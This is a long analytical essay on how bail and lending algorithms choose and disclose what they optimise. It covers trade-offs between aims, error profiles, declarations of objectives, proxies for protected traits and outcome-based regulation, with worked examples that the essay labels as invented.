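A student choosing between three universities can have preferences that form a cycle, and so can a county choosing between bail policies. Suppose release policies A, B and C rank in that order, from best to worst, for court attendance. For public safety the order is B, C, A, and for defendants' liberty it is C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three aims, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

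The county could avoid the circularity by deciding how much each aim matters, but that assumes the aims can be measured in a common unit. Philosophers test this assumption by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the choice becomes clear. Suppose a judge can't say which is worse, a week in jail for someone who would have returned or a missed hearing that delays a victim's case. If the two were equally bad, shortening the jail stay to six days would make it the less bad option. If the judge still can't choose, the two were not equally bad, and there may be no exact rate of exchange between them. There may also be a rate that the judge doesn't know.

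A lender can measure both kinds of mistake in dollars only because it counts no one's gains and losses but its own. A refused applicant may lose the chance to buy a car and get to work, and the lender's calculation leaves that out.

Kloumann and Tygert would set limits on conduct and leave trusted judges to resolve conflicts case by case. They compare this to a doctor who balances several test results differently for each patient instead of maximising a single health score. Much of their evidence is about how people choose, such as experiments in which people's preferences between gambles contradict each other. That evidence doesn't show that a court should avoid stating priorities. Their argument explains why any published weighting will meet reasonable objections, but it does little to help a judge choose between release and detention.

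### Rights that limit a goal

Laufer and colleagues distinguish between including a value in an optimisation's objective, where it can be traded off against other things, and treating it as a constraint, which rules out some options however much they would achieve. Many people think of rights as constraints of this kind, which philosophers call side constraints.

The formula for the decision threshold weighs the harm of needless detention against the harm of missed hearings. If a court counts a missed hearing as nine times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for jail is a 10% risk of missing a hearing. Of the people jailed with a risk just above that threshold, about nine in ten would have come back. Lowering the weight from nine to eight would not satisfy someone who believes that unconvicted people have a right not to be jailed on such a small chance, because they object to letting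 the benefits to others settle the question. The federal bail statute partly reflects this idea, since a judge must find that no conditions of release would be adequate before ordering detention.

A model's designer can add constraints, but Laufer and colleagues point out that these are often weak protection. Constraints don't guide the choice among permitted options, and the solution that scores best on the model's objective often lies at the limit. A property developer who must include some rent-controlled flats will tend to build the minimum. Similarly, a court that tried only to minimise missed hearings, with a 30-day limit on detention, would tend to hold people for all 30 days. If the constraint referred to predicted risk, the right it protects would also depend on an uncertain estimate. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lum and others which found that models of missed hearings can put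 defendants with the same true risk into very different categories.

Putting a value in the wrong place, or leaving it out, is one of six problems that Laufer and colleagues think users of optimisation neglect. The other five are:

- treating connected decisions as separate, as when a court sets bail without considering how the amount will affect later behaviour;
- ignoring other people's interests and choices, as when a lender's objective covers only its own profit;
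- measuring the wrong thing, or measuring it badly;
- solving a simplified version of the problem without saying how far the answer may be from the best one; and
- calling a decision "optimal" as though that justified it.

Laufer and colleagues point out that an optimisation problem still has an optimal solution if "minimise" is replaced with "maximise", and that someone can invent an objective afterwards to fit a decision already made. They don't think these problems are inevitable. They want people to document their choices, which puts them closer to the supporters of written objectives than to Wang and colleagues.

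### Procedure, desert and individual judgement

Two courts could detain the same people and get the same results, even if one hears each defendant before deciding and the other sends out a score and an order. They would rate equally on an objective that counts only missed hearings and arrests. But a defendant would have good reason to prefer the hearing, which offers a chance to correct the record and learn the reasons for the decision. Upstart's applicants can upload missing documents after a refusal but, according to Wang and colleagues, can't challenge the model itself as wrong or unfair.

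Predictions also leave out what people deserve. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American health workers were among the first to receive them, partly because they had put themselves in danger for others. Wang and colleagues point out that a ranking by risk of death would have ignored that reason. In bail, an unconvicted defendant doesn't yet deserve any punishment, and the objection is that they can lose their liberty because of facts they didn't choose, such as the two points the PSA adds for being 22 or younger. Objections based on desert are easier for lenders to answer, because credit is not normally a reward for good conduct.

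A related complaint is that a score describes a group. In the example of ten released defendants, the court could not tell from the 33% score which of the three people it was based on a new defendant resembled. A judge who learns that a defendant missed an earlier court date because of a hospital stay can disregard the absence. The New York bail study suggests that judges, on average, use such extra information badly, which weakens the case for relying on their judgement, but a defendant may still be entitled to have the explanation heard.

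### The smallest total and the worst-off person

Empirical risk minimisation takes no account of which people bear the errors. Suppose a court can prevent the same number of missed hearings by jailing ten people for three days each or two people for 12 days each. Jailing two people gives a smaller total, 24 days against 30, but each of them might lose a job. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the harm to person *i*, the court has to choose between

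$$\min \sum_i h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min \max_i h_i$$

A developer can write a formula that minimises total harm or one that minimises the harm to whoever suffers most. The objection is therefore to adding up harms by habit, and it does not rule out a mathematical objective.

### Predicting misconduct and changing its causes

The same conflict arises when a court has help to offer. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish between people who are at high risk and people whom an action would help most. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if a defendant would miss court without supervision, and *Y*(1) be 1 if the defendant would miss it with supervision. With *X* for the facts on file, *E* for an average over similar people and *t* for a cutoff, a court could supervise those for whom

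$$E[Y(0)\mid X] > t \qquad \text{or those for whom} \qquad E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X] > t$$

Supervision can be assigned by a defendant's risk or by how much it would reduce that risk. Suppose a programme has one place, which would cut one defendant's risk of missing a hearing from 60% to 55% or another's from 30% to 10%. Giving it to the riskier defendant prevents 0.05 missed hearings on average, while giving it to the other prevents 0.20. A court might still prefer to help the person most likely to miss a hearing. Liu and colleagues accept that as a moral position but say the court should defend it openly, without assuming it is also the most efficient choice.

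The researchers examined data from Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used PSA scores to recommend supervised release, including electronic monitoring. Supervision seemed to reduce missed hearings slightly more for riskier defendants, which favours choosing by risk. But at similar levels of risk, the estimated benefit was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A cutoff based only on risk would therefore recommend supervision for some people who gained little from it. They warn that their estimates are too uncertain to settle policy. Estimating effects is also harder than estimating risk, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without supervision.

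Prediction is sometimes enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella will keep them dry and won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real decision like this. Jailing someone comes close if the court cares only about the next hearing, since a person in custody is very unlikely to miss it. The criticism therefore applies better to bail amounts, supervision and loan terms than to the choice between jail and release.

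Green argues that even this choice looks different over a longer period. Tools usually predict behaviour over six months to two years, and releasing someone always gives them more opportunity to offend during that time than detaining them. A court that considers only predicted crime will therefore always see release as a risk. Green cites research that found that pretrial detention makes people more likely to plead guilty and that time in jail makes later crime more likely, so detention does not reduce crime in the end.

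As Liu and colleagues summarise it, a 2018 paper by Barabas and others argued that forecasting misconduct neither makes it less likely nor explains its causes. Reminders before hearings, for instance, can reduce missed court dates, but ranking defendants by risk wouldn't lead anyone to think of them. Old forecasts can also hide the effects of reform. If a county starts sending reminders, a model fitted to earlier cases will overstate the risk, a problem that Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions". Liu and colleagues also mention a project by Meyer and others that instead predicted harms the justice system might do to defendants, such as long sentences.

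Green fears that scores will crowd out larger reforms by making detention look scientific and protecting officials from criticism. This political effect is plausible but not inevitable, since a county can use a score and also send court reminders. Green judges these tools by the aims of the prison abolition movement. Someone who only wants fewer needless detentions could accept most of his evidence and still support a well-run tool.

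### The comparison with judges and loan officers

The best reply to all these critics is that judges and loan officers face the same choices and make them out of sight. A judge who jails a defendant has put safety or court attendance ahead of liberty, even if the judge would never express this as a number. Abebe and colleagues point out that vague standards can leave important decisions to people with little supervision, whose biases then matter more.

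This reply works well against the argument that values have no common unit, because the judge has to choose anyway. It is weaker against the argument from rights, since a judge can refuse to jail someone however useful detention would be. It also doesn't show that a hearing lacks value.

Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that formal scores have made some discrimination easier to see. But they argue that human decision-makers can keep debating what fairness requires, while a formula applies one fixed view to everyone. That is an advantage only if judges do debate it, and a rushed bail hearing may leave little time for that.

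Green adds that a tool moves human discretion elsewhere. In one study he cites, staff played down risk factors for minority defendants accused of minor offences to produce low scores, and played them up for people accused of sexual or violent crimes to produce high ones. A fair test would therefore compare a judge working alone with everyone involved in producing and using the score. Liu and colleagues want researchers to make that comparison by measuring what happens to people under each arrangement.

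Critics also say there are more than two options. A legislature could require release for certain charges and a full hearing for others, using categories the public can understand and debate. Wang and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, though they admit that well-organised groups can shape the categories in their favour. They also suggest lotteries for some scarce goods but think these may be unsuitable for bail.

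The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, found that Upstart's credit model approved more applicants, at lower interest rates, than existing models did across all protected groups. Wang and colleagues call comparison with traditional scoring a weak standard because traditional scoring has its own inequalities, but it may be the only alternative for an applicant who needs a loan now.

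Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. So even their view requires comparing the tool with the judge or loan officer, and they want its developer to do this before anyone is jailed or refused credit because of it.

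## The view that whoever uses a model must declare what it optimises

Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that a predictive tool is legitimate before anyone relies on it. Other scholars would allow such tools but require whoever uses one to declare what it optimises. These scholars think the main danger is that a model can serve somebody's interests without the public knowing whose.

Even a fully accurate model can be used for different objectives. A lender that could forecast perfectly who will pay late might refuse those people, offer them smaller instalments, or seek them out because late payers generate fees. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example from navigation software, where identical traffic models send drivers along different roads depending on whether the software minimises travel time or fuel. Cofone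 and Strandburg (2026) develop the legal case for disclosure in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, arguing that nobody should assume that the people who build or use these systems act in society's best interest.

### How an undeclared aim gets in

Every project starts with someone turning a broad aim into a prediction task. The researchers Passi and Barocas have studied this step, which they call problem formulation. A county that wants safer streets, for example, needs a recorded outcome to predict. Its database already contains arrests, so the analyst uses them without anyone debating the choice.

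For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, about machine learning projects in five countries outside the United States. One police modeller explained that their force had very few reports of human trafficking until a tip-off led officers to look into car washes. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes, because it had learned where the police had looked.

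Masking is the deliberate use of the same freedom. Suppose 5% of borrowers in each of two neighbourhoods fall 90 days behind on a loan. In the first, 20% fall 30 days behind at some point, because many people there have irregular wages, and in the second 10% do. A lender that wants fewer customers from the first neighbourhood can define a bad loan as one that is 30 days late. The definition sounds prudent, and the lender's statisticians can do everything else honestly. An auditor who checks only how well the model predicts its target will find nothing wrong.

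A court or lender that buys a commercial tool can also adopt the vendor's aim without noticing. These tools come with a target, risk categories and often a suggested cut-off, which the buyer may take for technical settings but the vendor chose for its own reasons. Cofone and Strandburg discuss PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. They argue that police departments complain to the vendor if the program misses a crime but not if it raises a false alarm, and that the people it wrongly flags have no say. A vendor in that position has good reason to sell a tool that warns too often.

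Buyers may also lack the safeguards that made a tool work elsewhere. In a national policing project that Veale describes, intelligence officers used local knowledge to correct the predictions before patrols acted on them. A developer on the project said that other precincts sometimes gave this job to people who weren't quite qualified.

After a court has approved a tool, someone can still change the threshold, as officials did in New Jersey for gun charges. Staff can also change the objective by departing from the tool's recommendations. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, point out that if staff can override an algorithm freely, the officials who chose it have no control over the aims it serves. Even when staff can override only a small share of cases, officials can choose the wrong algorithm if they don't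 take those overrides into account.

Trade secrecy makes it harder to discover what a model optimises. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, warned that secret credit scoring makes it difficult for people who feel wronged to press their case.

### Concealment, drift and neglect

These routes involve very different degrees of blame. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that uses optimisation to find the cheapest textiles and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. Leaving those conditions out of the model was careless if the designer didn't know about them, but deliberate if the designer did. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as emails, minutes or the alternatives the company rejected.

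An objective can also drift even if nobody was careless or dishonest at the start. A lender might set a sensible cut-off for small loans, then start offering larger loans and forget to revisit the cut-off. A county might add a new offence to its list of violent crimes without checking how that affects the scores.

A duty to declare the objective would work best against neglect, because someone would have to answer questions about the objective that nobody had asked. It would also expose gradual changes in the objective if users had to record each change with a date and the name of the person responsible. Concealment is harder to prevent, since a person with a shameful aim can lie in the declaration, but a court would then have a definite statement to test.

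### Courts and lenders as agents of the public

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose effort and choices it can't fully observe. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and whoever designs or uses a decision algorithm as its agent. This role is easy to accept for a court because it exercises power on the public's behalf. They also apply it to lenders because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give lenders duties to the public as well as to their owners.

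Supporters of this view admit that the case is less clear for private firms and that people disagree about how far such duties go. A lender could reply that it acts for its shareholders wherever the law leaves it a choice. On this argument, the public's claim to know whether a lender treats groups differently is therefore stronger than its claim to know how much the lender earns on each loan.

An agent can fail the public by making too little effort when outsiders can't tell how much better the decisions could be. It can also focus on avoiding the mistakes people notice. A released defendant who commits a crime may make the news, but a defendant jailed for no good reason probably won't, so officials may prefer a lower threshold for detention than the public would choose. Using an algorithm doesn't remove this temptation, because officials can act on it when they design or buy the tool. They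 also have a motive to resist disclosure, since it exposes them to embarrassment and legal risk while other people get most of the benefit.

To detect such problems, Cofone and Strandburg would require every user of an important decision algorithm to publish the algorithm's error profile, a table showing how often it makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each major group. Suppose a county tests its bail tool on 1,000 defendants whom judges released, of whom 140 missed a hearing and 860 did not. The county then lowers the cut-off at which the tool recommends detention, without announcing it.

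| | Approved cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for detention | 200 | 400 |
| Recommended for detention but attended every hearing | 140 (16% of 860) | 305 (35% of 860) |
| Recommended for release but missed a hearing | 80 (57% of 140) | 45 (32% of 140) |

The lower cut-off would catch 35 more people who missed hearings but cause 165 more needless detentions, nearly five for each additional person caught. Anyone comparing the two profiles could see that the balance between missed hearings and needless detentions had changed, even if the county had announced nothing and the model was the same.

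Cofone and Strandburg would use the profile to decide who has to explain what. If a tool makes few mistakes of either kind for every group, they see little reason to suspect its designers. If it makes many of both kinds, the user should have to justify using it at all. Most tools probably fall in between, and for those they would check whether one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, or whether the errors differ between groups. An average can hide a difference between groups. A tool that is right for 97% of one group and 65% of another has an overall error rate of about 10% if the second group makes up 22% of the people it judges.

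An error profile in which one kind of mistake is more common than the other can be justified. Criminal trials, for example, are supposed to let ten guilty people go free rather than punish one innocent person. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a presumption that the user can rebut by giving a good reason for the imbalance. If the user has none, further disclosure follows in stages. The public would first see the error profile, the target variable, the sources of the data, and how well those data represent the people being assessed. Auditors or a regulator might then see more detail about the model, including parts of its code.

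This is a practical way to decide where to look first, but error profiles have limits in bail. A county can test its tool only on released defendants, and this problem, known as selective labels, hides much of the needless detention, which is the harm officials are most tempted to ignore. A difference between groups also proves little by itself, since different rearrest rates will usually produce one. Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they say that equal profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a tool is unbiased, because a profile that counts arrests as crimes will contain whatever bias the police had.

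An error profile also cannot show why a court or lender made its choices. Two lenders could wrongly refuse the same applicants, one to avoid losses and the other because those applicants rarely pay late fees.

### What a declaration would contain

Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report, in which designers explain what a system optimises and update the explanation as the system changes. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They argue that the same questions about what a system optimises apply to ordinary prediction models, which they describe as a special case where the reward is accuracy and only one step is considered. A lender that refits its model every year on the borrowers it approved is already in a process with more than one step, because this year's cut-off determines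 whose repayments next year's model can learn from.

Developers already write "model cards", short descriptions of how a model performs. Gilbert and colleagues object that these don't record why the designers chose a particular method, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy proposal, recommends that both regulators and designers use Reward Reports alongside model cards. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a Reward Report has six sections, one of which contains a log of every change to the system. Gilbert and colleagues' worked examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, so courts and lenders would need to adapt the format.

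A declaration for bail or credit would have to cover both the model and the decision rule, and name the people responsible. The two example declarations below are invented.

| | Invented declaration for a county bail tool | Invented declaration for a personal-loan lender |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At least one missed hearing before the case ends | A payment 90 days late within 18 months |
| Aims left out | Harm to the defendant's job, home and family; new arrests | Harm to refused applicants; hardship among borrowers who repay |
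| Relative cost of errors | One needless detention counts the same as one missed hearing | A good loan earns $400, of which $90 is late fees; a bad loan loses $4,600 |
| Threshold | Detention hearing if predicted risk is above 50% | Refusal if predicted risk is above 8% |
| Who chose | The vendor chose the target; the county's pretrial committee chose the threshold, by seven votes to two | The score's vendor chose the target; the lender's credit committee chose the threshold |
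| Who gains | Victims and witnesses, through fewer delays; the court, through fewer wasted sessions | The lender's owners; borrowers who repay comfortably |
| What triggers a review | Any change to the threshold; missed hearings five points above or below the forecast for six months; the start of text-message reminders | Any change to the threshold; late fees above a quarter of income from good loans |

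Readers can dispute each entry. A defence lawyer might argue that a needless detention is worse than a missed hearing. If the committee agreed that it was three times as bad, the threshold formula would move the cut-off from 50% to 75%, and the tool would recommend far fewer detention hearings.

The lender's figures are more revealing. Its cut-off follows from its costs, since 400/(400 + 4,600) is 8%. Without the late fees, a good loan would earn $310 and the cut-off would fall to about 6.3%, so the lender accepts applicants with a risk between 6.3% and 8% only because it expects fees from its borrowers. Those fees might be a fair price for giving riskier people credit or a sign of an exploitative objective. A regulator can't tell which from the declaration, but can use it to decide what to ask. The evidence on real lenders needs separate treatment.

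### Who declares, to whom, when and with what penalty

A legislature that wanted such declarations would first have to decide who makes them. The developer knows the target, the loss function and the past cases, while the court or lender knows the threshold and the prices. Making the court or lender responsible for the whole declaration would stop each side from blaming the other. A county could then refuse to buy from a vendor that wouldn't supply its part. Cofone and Strandburg cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who notes that governments can write such conditions into their contracts. But a small county may have little bargaining power, so the law might have to bind the vendor as well.

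If judges or loan officers can depart from the model's recommendation, the declaration should also include how often they do so and in which direction. Otherwise, as Tschiatschek and colleagues' argument implies, senior officials would be declaring an objective they don't control.

There are several possible audiences, and each could receive a different part:

- **The public** can judge the aims and the relative cost of errors, and Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure the gold standard. Few people can do much with code.
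- **A regulator or independent auditor** can examine confidential details. But an auditor paid by the lender has a principal-agent problem of its own, and a regulator may grow too close to the industry.
- **A court** can order disclosure to one side's lawyers and experts and forbid them to pass it on. This helps only people who are already in a legal dispute.
- **The defendant or applicant** needs to know which target and threshold applied to their case, which goes beyond the reasons that lenders must already give when they refuse someone.

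A declaration written after a scandal can be made to fit the decision. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues propose documentation that designers complete before a system is in use and keep revising afterwards. A sensible rule would require a declaration before the first decision and a dated entry for every later change to the target, the past cases, the threshold or the prices. If changes were reported only once a year, a county could jail people for months under an undisclosed threshold.

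The penalty should depend on what went wrong. A fine might suit a lender that files late, but it has to exceed what the lender gained by waiting. For a county, a fine mostly moves public money around, so suspending the tool until the declaration is complete would work better. In a dispute about an undeclared aim, a court could presume against the party that failed to keep the record, much as Cofone and Strandburg would make users justify suspicious error profiles. A knowingly false declaration deserves a harsher penalty, perhaps personal liability for whoever signed it. Defendants would also need a remedy, such as a new hearing for anyone a judge jailed on the recommendation of a tool with an undisclosed threshold.

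### Gaming, trade secrets and boilerplate

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing how a system works creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. They are responding to officials, who often warn that people will game a system once they know how it works. The tool must be a loose enough substitute for what matters, people must be able to change the disclosed facts, they must be able to do so easily, and the change must improve their score without making them more deserving. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count isn't gaming the system, because paying on time makes them more deserving of credit.

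Declaring a model's target and threshold gives people little help in gaming it, because they can't alter either. A defendant who knows that the county predicts missed hearings and acts when the risk reaches 50% still can't change their age or past convictions. The main danger is in publishing the weights of inputs that people can change, such as the number of store cards a borrower holds, and a declaration of the objective doesn't need to include those weights.

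Some public bodies already separate disclosing what a model predicts from disclosing the indicators it uses. A tax agency in Veale's study told its own auditors what a model was predicting and for which kinds of business, but withheld the individual risk indicators in case the auditors followed those instead of the model's results. He found that most worries about gaming were precautionary, not based on experience with working systems. British and Dutch prison services had gone further and published the weights in their models of reoffending. His interviews date from 2016 and don't represent public bodies in general, but they are evidence against the claim that secrecy is unavoidable.

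The usual defence of trade secrecy is that firms won't invest in better tools if rivals can copy them. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a government commissions a tool, because the contract already pays for the development. The argument is stronger for a product that a vendor sells to many customers. Even then, secrecy encourages better tools only if buyers can tell which tools are better, and a court may use a bail tool for years without learning whether it is any good. None of Veale's interviewees mentioned trade secrecy as an obstacle, though many of their agencies had built their own systems or kept the rights to them.

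The lender in the specimen has a stronger objection, since its rivals would like to know that it earns $400 on a good loan. It could give the dollar amounts to a regulator and tell the public only that it counts a bad loan as 11.5 times as costly as a wrongly refused good one, and that late fees make up 22.5% of its earnings on good loans. Rivals would still learn something, but the public would know what the lender was trading off.

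Vague declarations may be the hardest problem to solve. Cofone and Strandburg cite research which found that the AI disclosures required by European data protection law are often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on. A county could write that its tool "balances safety and fairness". The law could rule out such answers by requiring numbers, names and the alternatives the deployer rejected. Staff can produce these if asked early enough. One contractor told Veale that their team agreed a target accuracy of around 75% with a police force before building anything, then let the force choose between versions of the model with and without sensitive variables.

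A precise declaration can still be unhelpful. A lender might truthfully declare that it maximises long-term profit, which would tell applicants almost nothing unless the lender also had to show where the profit comes from. Someone would also have to check that the declaration matched the model. And because a duty to declare an objective doesn't forbid any objective, a lender could honestly declare that it profits from borrowers who fall behind, then carry on as before.

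## The view that the law should test results rather than objectives

An honest declaration of an algorithm's objective may leave borrowers no better off, so some scholars want regulators to look at results instead: who gets a loan and at what price, who is jailed, and who is harmed. An objective is a poor guide to these results. The hospital score's target, medical cost, sounded harmless, yet the score passed over sick black patients. A lender that only wants profit can also help borrowers. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) quotes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finding that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

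### When other inputs carry the same information

Gillis argues that regulators can't judge a credit model by checking what goes into it. American fair lending law forbids disparate treatment, which means deliberate discrimination or the direct use of a characteristic such as race. Lawyers have usually enforced this rule, and the rule against disparate impact, by examining a lender's inputs. Lenders also point to their inputs to defend themselves. After a complaint that a man had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's on an Apple credit card, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms were not given customers' gender.

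That reply proves little if the other facts on file reveal gender. Gillis tested this kind of inference on mortgage applications in Boston. She removed each applicant's age and used the remaining facts, mostly traditional ones about borrowers and their loans, to predict whether the applicant was older or younger than the local median. Given one older and one younger applicant picked at random, her model ranked them correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When she did the same for marital status, the figure was 90%. A lender that also had shopping histories could probably make more accurate predictions.

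Her result shows that a model could predict an applicant's age, but it doesn't prove that any lender's model does. She thinks the danger is greatest when the forbidden characteristic itself helps predict default, because fitting the model then favours any combination of inputs that reveals it.

Stricter rules on inputs also have problems. A law could ban close substitutes for race, such as zip codes, but in the Boston data ordinary credit information predicted race better than zip codes did. A law could instead allow only inputs on an approved list, but a list of only traditional inputs would shut out people who lack them. In 2010, 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one that a commercial model couldn't score.

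Hiding race from an algorithm can even widen the gap between groups, as it did in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of college admissions. In one of Gillis's examples, two groups are equally able to repay, but discrimination keeps many capable people in the minority group out of college. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender has 800 white and 200 minority borrowers, and 10% of each group default. Half the white borrowers and a quarter of the minority borrowers went to college, and 7% of these graduates default in both groups. Among borrowers who didn't go to college, 13% of white borrowers default but only 11% of minority borrowers, because more of the minority borrowers are capable people whom colleges turned away. A model without access to race has to predict the same risk, 12.45%, for everyone who didn't go to college. Its average prediction is then 9.7% for white borrowers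 and 11.1% for minority borrowers, although the true rates are equal. With access to race, it would predict an average of 10% for both groups.

Gillis doesn't claim that including race always helps, and she notes that using it may be illegal even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. *Big Data and Discrimination*, her earlier essay with Jann Spiess, also found that restricting inputs could have little effect on price gaps or increase them. The default rates in her simulations are artificial, so the simulations show how the mechanism works but don't measure its size among real lenders.

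She proposes that regulators run a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers and examine the resulting prices. They could check whether similar borrowers pay similar prices, and whether the rule widens or narrows the gaps left by the lender's previous method. This would be a considerable change because discrimination law has always been resistant to tests based on outcomes alone, as Oxford Law Blogs' *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020) explains.

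Bartlett, Morse and colleagues defend the older approach in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*. They worry that policies aimed at outputs may permit illegitimate discrimination, or may require corrections that courts would strike down. They propose a statistical test of each input, designed to stop a model from systematically penalising members of a protected group who have the quality the decision-maker legitimately wants. The test could catch the college problem, though it is less clear that it could catch 40 inputs that are harmless separately but together reveal a borrower's age.

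### A regulator that can't read the whole model

A regulator that wants to predict a model's results before anyone uses it needs some way to examine the model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask how much a regulator can achieve if the model is too complex to understand fully. In their account, the lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment, while the regulator wants both accuracy and something else, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or better predictions in a recession.

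The regulator sees only what the researchers call an explanation. This is the simple formula that comes closest to reproducing the model's scores from a handful of variables. The process has three steps:

1. The regulator picks the variables and sets the weight that each must have in the explanation.
2. The lender fits any model it likes, however complex, as long as its explanation has those weights.
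3. The regulator checks the explanation before the lender uses the model.

The lender's best response is to comply on the variables the explanation covers and do as it likes with the rest, so the regulator's choice of variables matters a great deal. Suppose a model uses past defaults and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on their home. The credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a recession, and the lender and regulator disagree only about how to treat it. The lender can go on treating it as a good sign if the explanation covers only past defaults, but the regulator can correct this if the explanation includes the credit line.

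Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of explanation "agnostic", because the regulator picks the variables that best summarise the model as a whole. In a "targeted" explanation, the regulator picks the variables that best predict where its preferred scores differ from the lender's. If the disagreement is about racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race.

A regulator could also ban complex models and dictate a simple formula. To compare the two policies, let *f<sub>L</sub>* be the lender's preferred model and *f<sub>R</sub>* the regulator's. Let *x<sub>S</sub>* be the variables in the explanation and *x<sub>M</sub>* those in the simple formula, with *b* for the weights and *E* for an average over applicants. The regulator should allow complex models when

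$$\min_b E\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-b\cdot x_S)^2\big] \;<\; \min_b E\big[(f_R(x)-b\cdot x_M)^2\big]$$

The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected as much as the explanation allows. The right side is how far the best simple formula falls short of the regulator's ideal model. A ban is therefore better only if the two parties disagree too widely, or in too complicated a way, for a few variables to capture, or if simple formulas predict nearly as well as complex ones.

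### What the credit data showed

Blattner and colleagues tried these policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The main model, a set of boosted decision trees with 518 variables, was trained to predict any default within 24 months. Each explanation and each simple formula used five variables. The researchers fitted the models on 80% of the files, tested them on the rest, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gaps below are the number of percentage points by which minority borrowers fell behind others.

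| Policy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, no restriction | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Simple formula, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple formula, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Any model, agnostic explanation | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
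| Any model, regulator's choice | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |

The targeted explanation nearly eliminated the gap in approvals, and the lender's predictions were still more accurate than under either simple formula. The agnostic explanation mostly covered past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever paid late. The targeted one included the borrower's average card limit and recent card repayment habits, from which a regulator can learn more about unequal access to credit.

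The approval column, however, makes the targeted explanation look more effective than it was. Under it, the gap in predicted repayment was still about four points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple formula. A lender that used the scores to set interest rates could therefore approve the two groups equally often and still charge minority borrowers more.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a bad economy. The error there was 0.1778 with no restriction, 0.1564 with the agnostic explanation and 0.1555 with the targeted one, so the choice of explanation hardly mattered. But the error in a good economy rose, from 0.0932 to 0.1246 under the targeted explanation. These figures depend on the drastic assumption that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected would all default in a bad economy and that none would in a good one.

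The scheme is also demanding for the regulator, which needs the borrowers' data and the skill to fit its own preferred model in order to set the required weights. The study's racial comparison relied on guesses about race from names and addresses, and its main sample included only people who had obtained a card. But the study shows that a regulator with five well-chosen variables can achieve more than one that insists on understanding the whole model.

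### Disparate impact and the search for a better model

American law already has a procedure for judging results. A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The person bringing the case shows that a rule causes a substantial gap between groups.
2. The lender can answer that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The person bringing the case can still win by showing that a different rule would meet the same need with less harm.

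Regulators removed disparate impact from US credit rules in 2026, but its procedure is still a useful model for any test of results. Disparate impact has never helped defendants facing jail much, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination.

Models make the third step easier. A lender's statisticians can fit hundreds of versions with different inputs and settings, and record each version's accuracy and its approval rate for each group. They then discard the versions that predict noticeably worse than the current model and look for the smallest gap in approval rates among the rest. Suppose the current model approves 70% of white applicants and 58% of black applicants, and 5% of the people it approves default. If another version approves 69% and 63% with the same default rate, the lender will struggle to justify keeping the current one.

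Such alternatives can exist because many facts in a credit file overlap. A model can rely less on one fact and more on another without losing accuracy, but different people will end up above the cut-off. Blattner and colleagues used different methods to fit nine models to their data, and the models' average errors ranged only from 0.0934 to 0.0973.

Someone still has to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up. The targeted explanation raised the error by about 10%, so a lender could argue that it did not produce an equally accurate model. The plaintiff could reply that the new error, 0.1031, matched what the researchers got using only a commercial credit score. The best of several hundred versions in a search may also have a small gap by luck, so the statisticians should check it on applicants they haven't used before. Because they choose between versions by looking at race, the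 search could also lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

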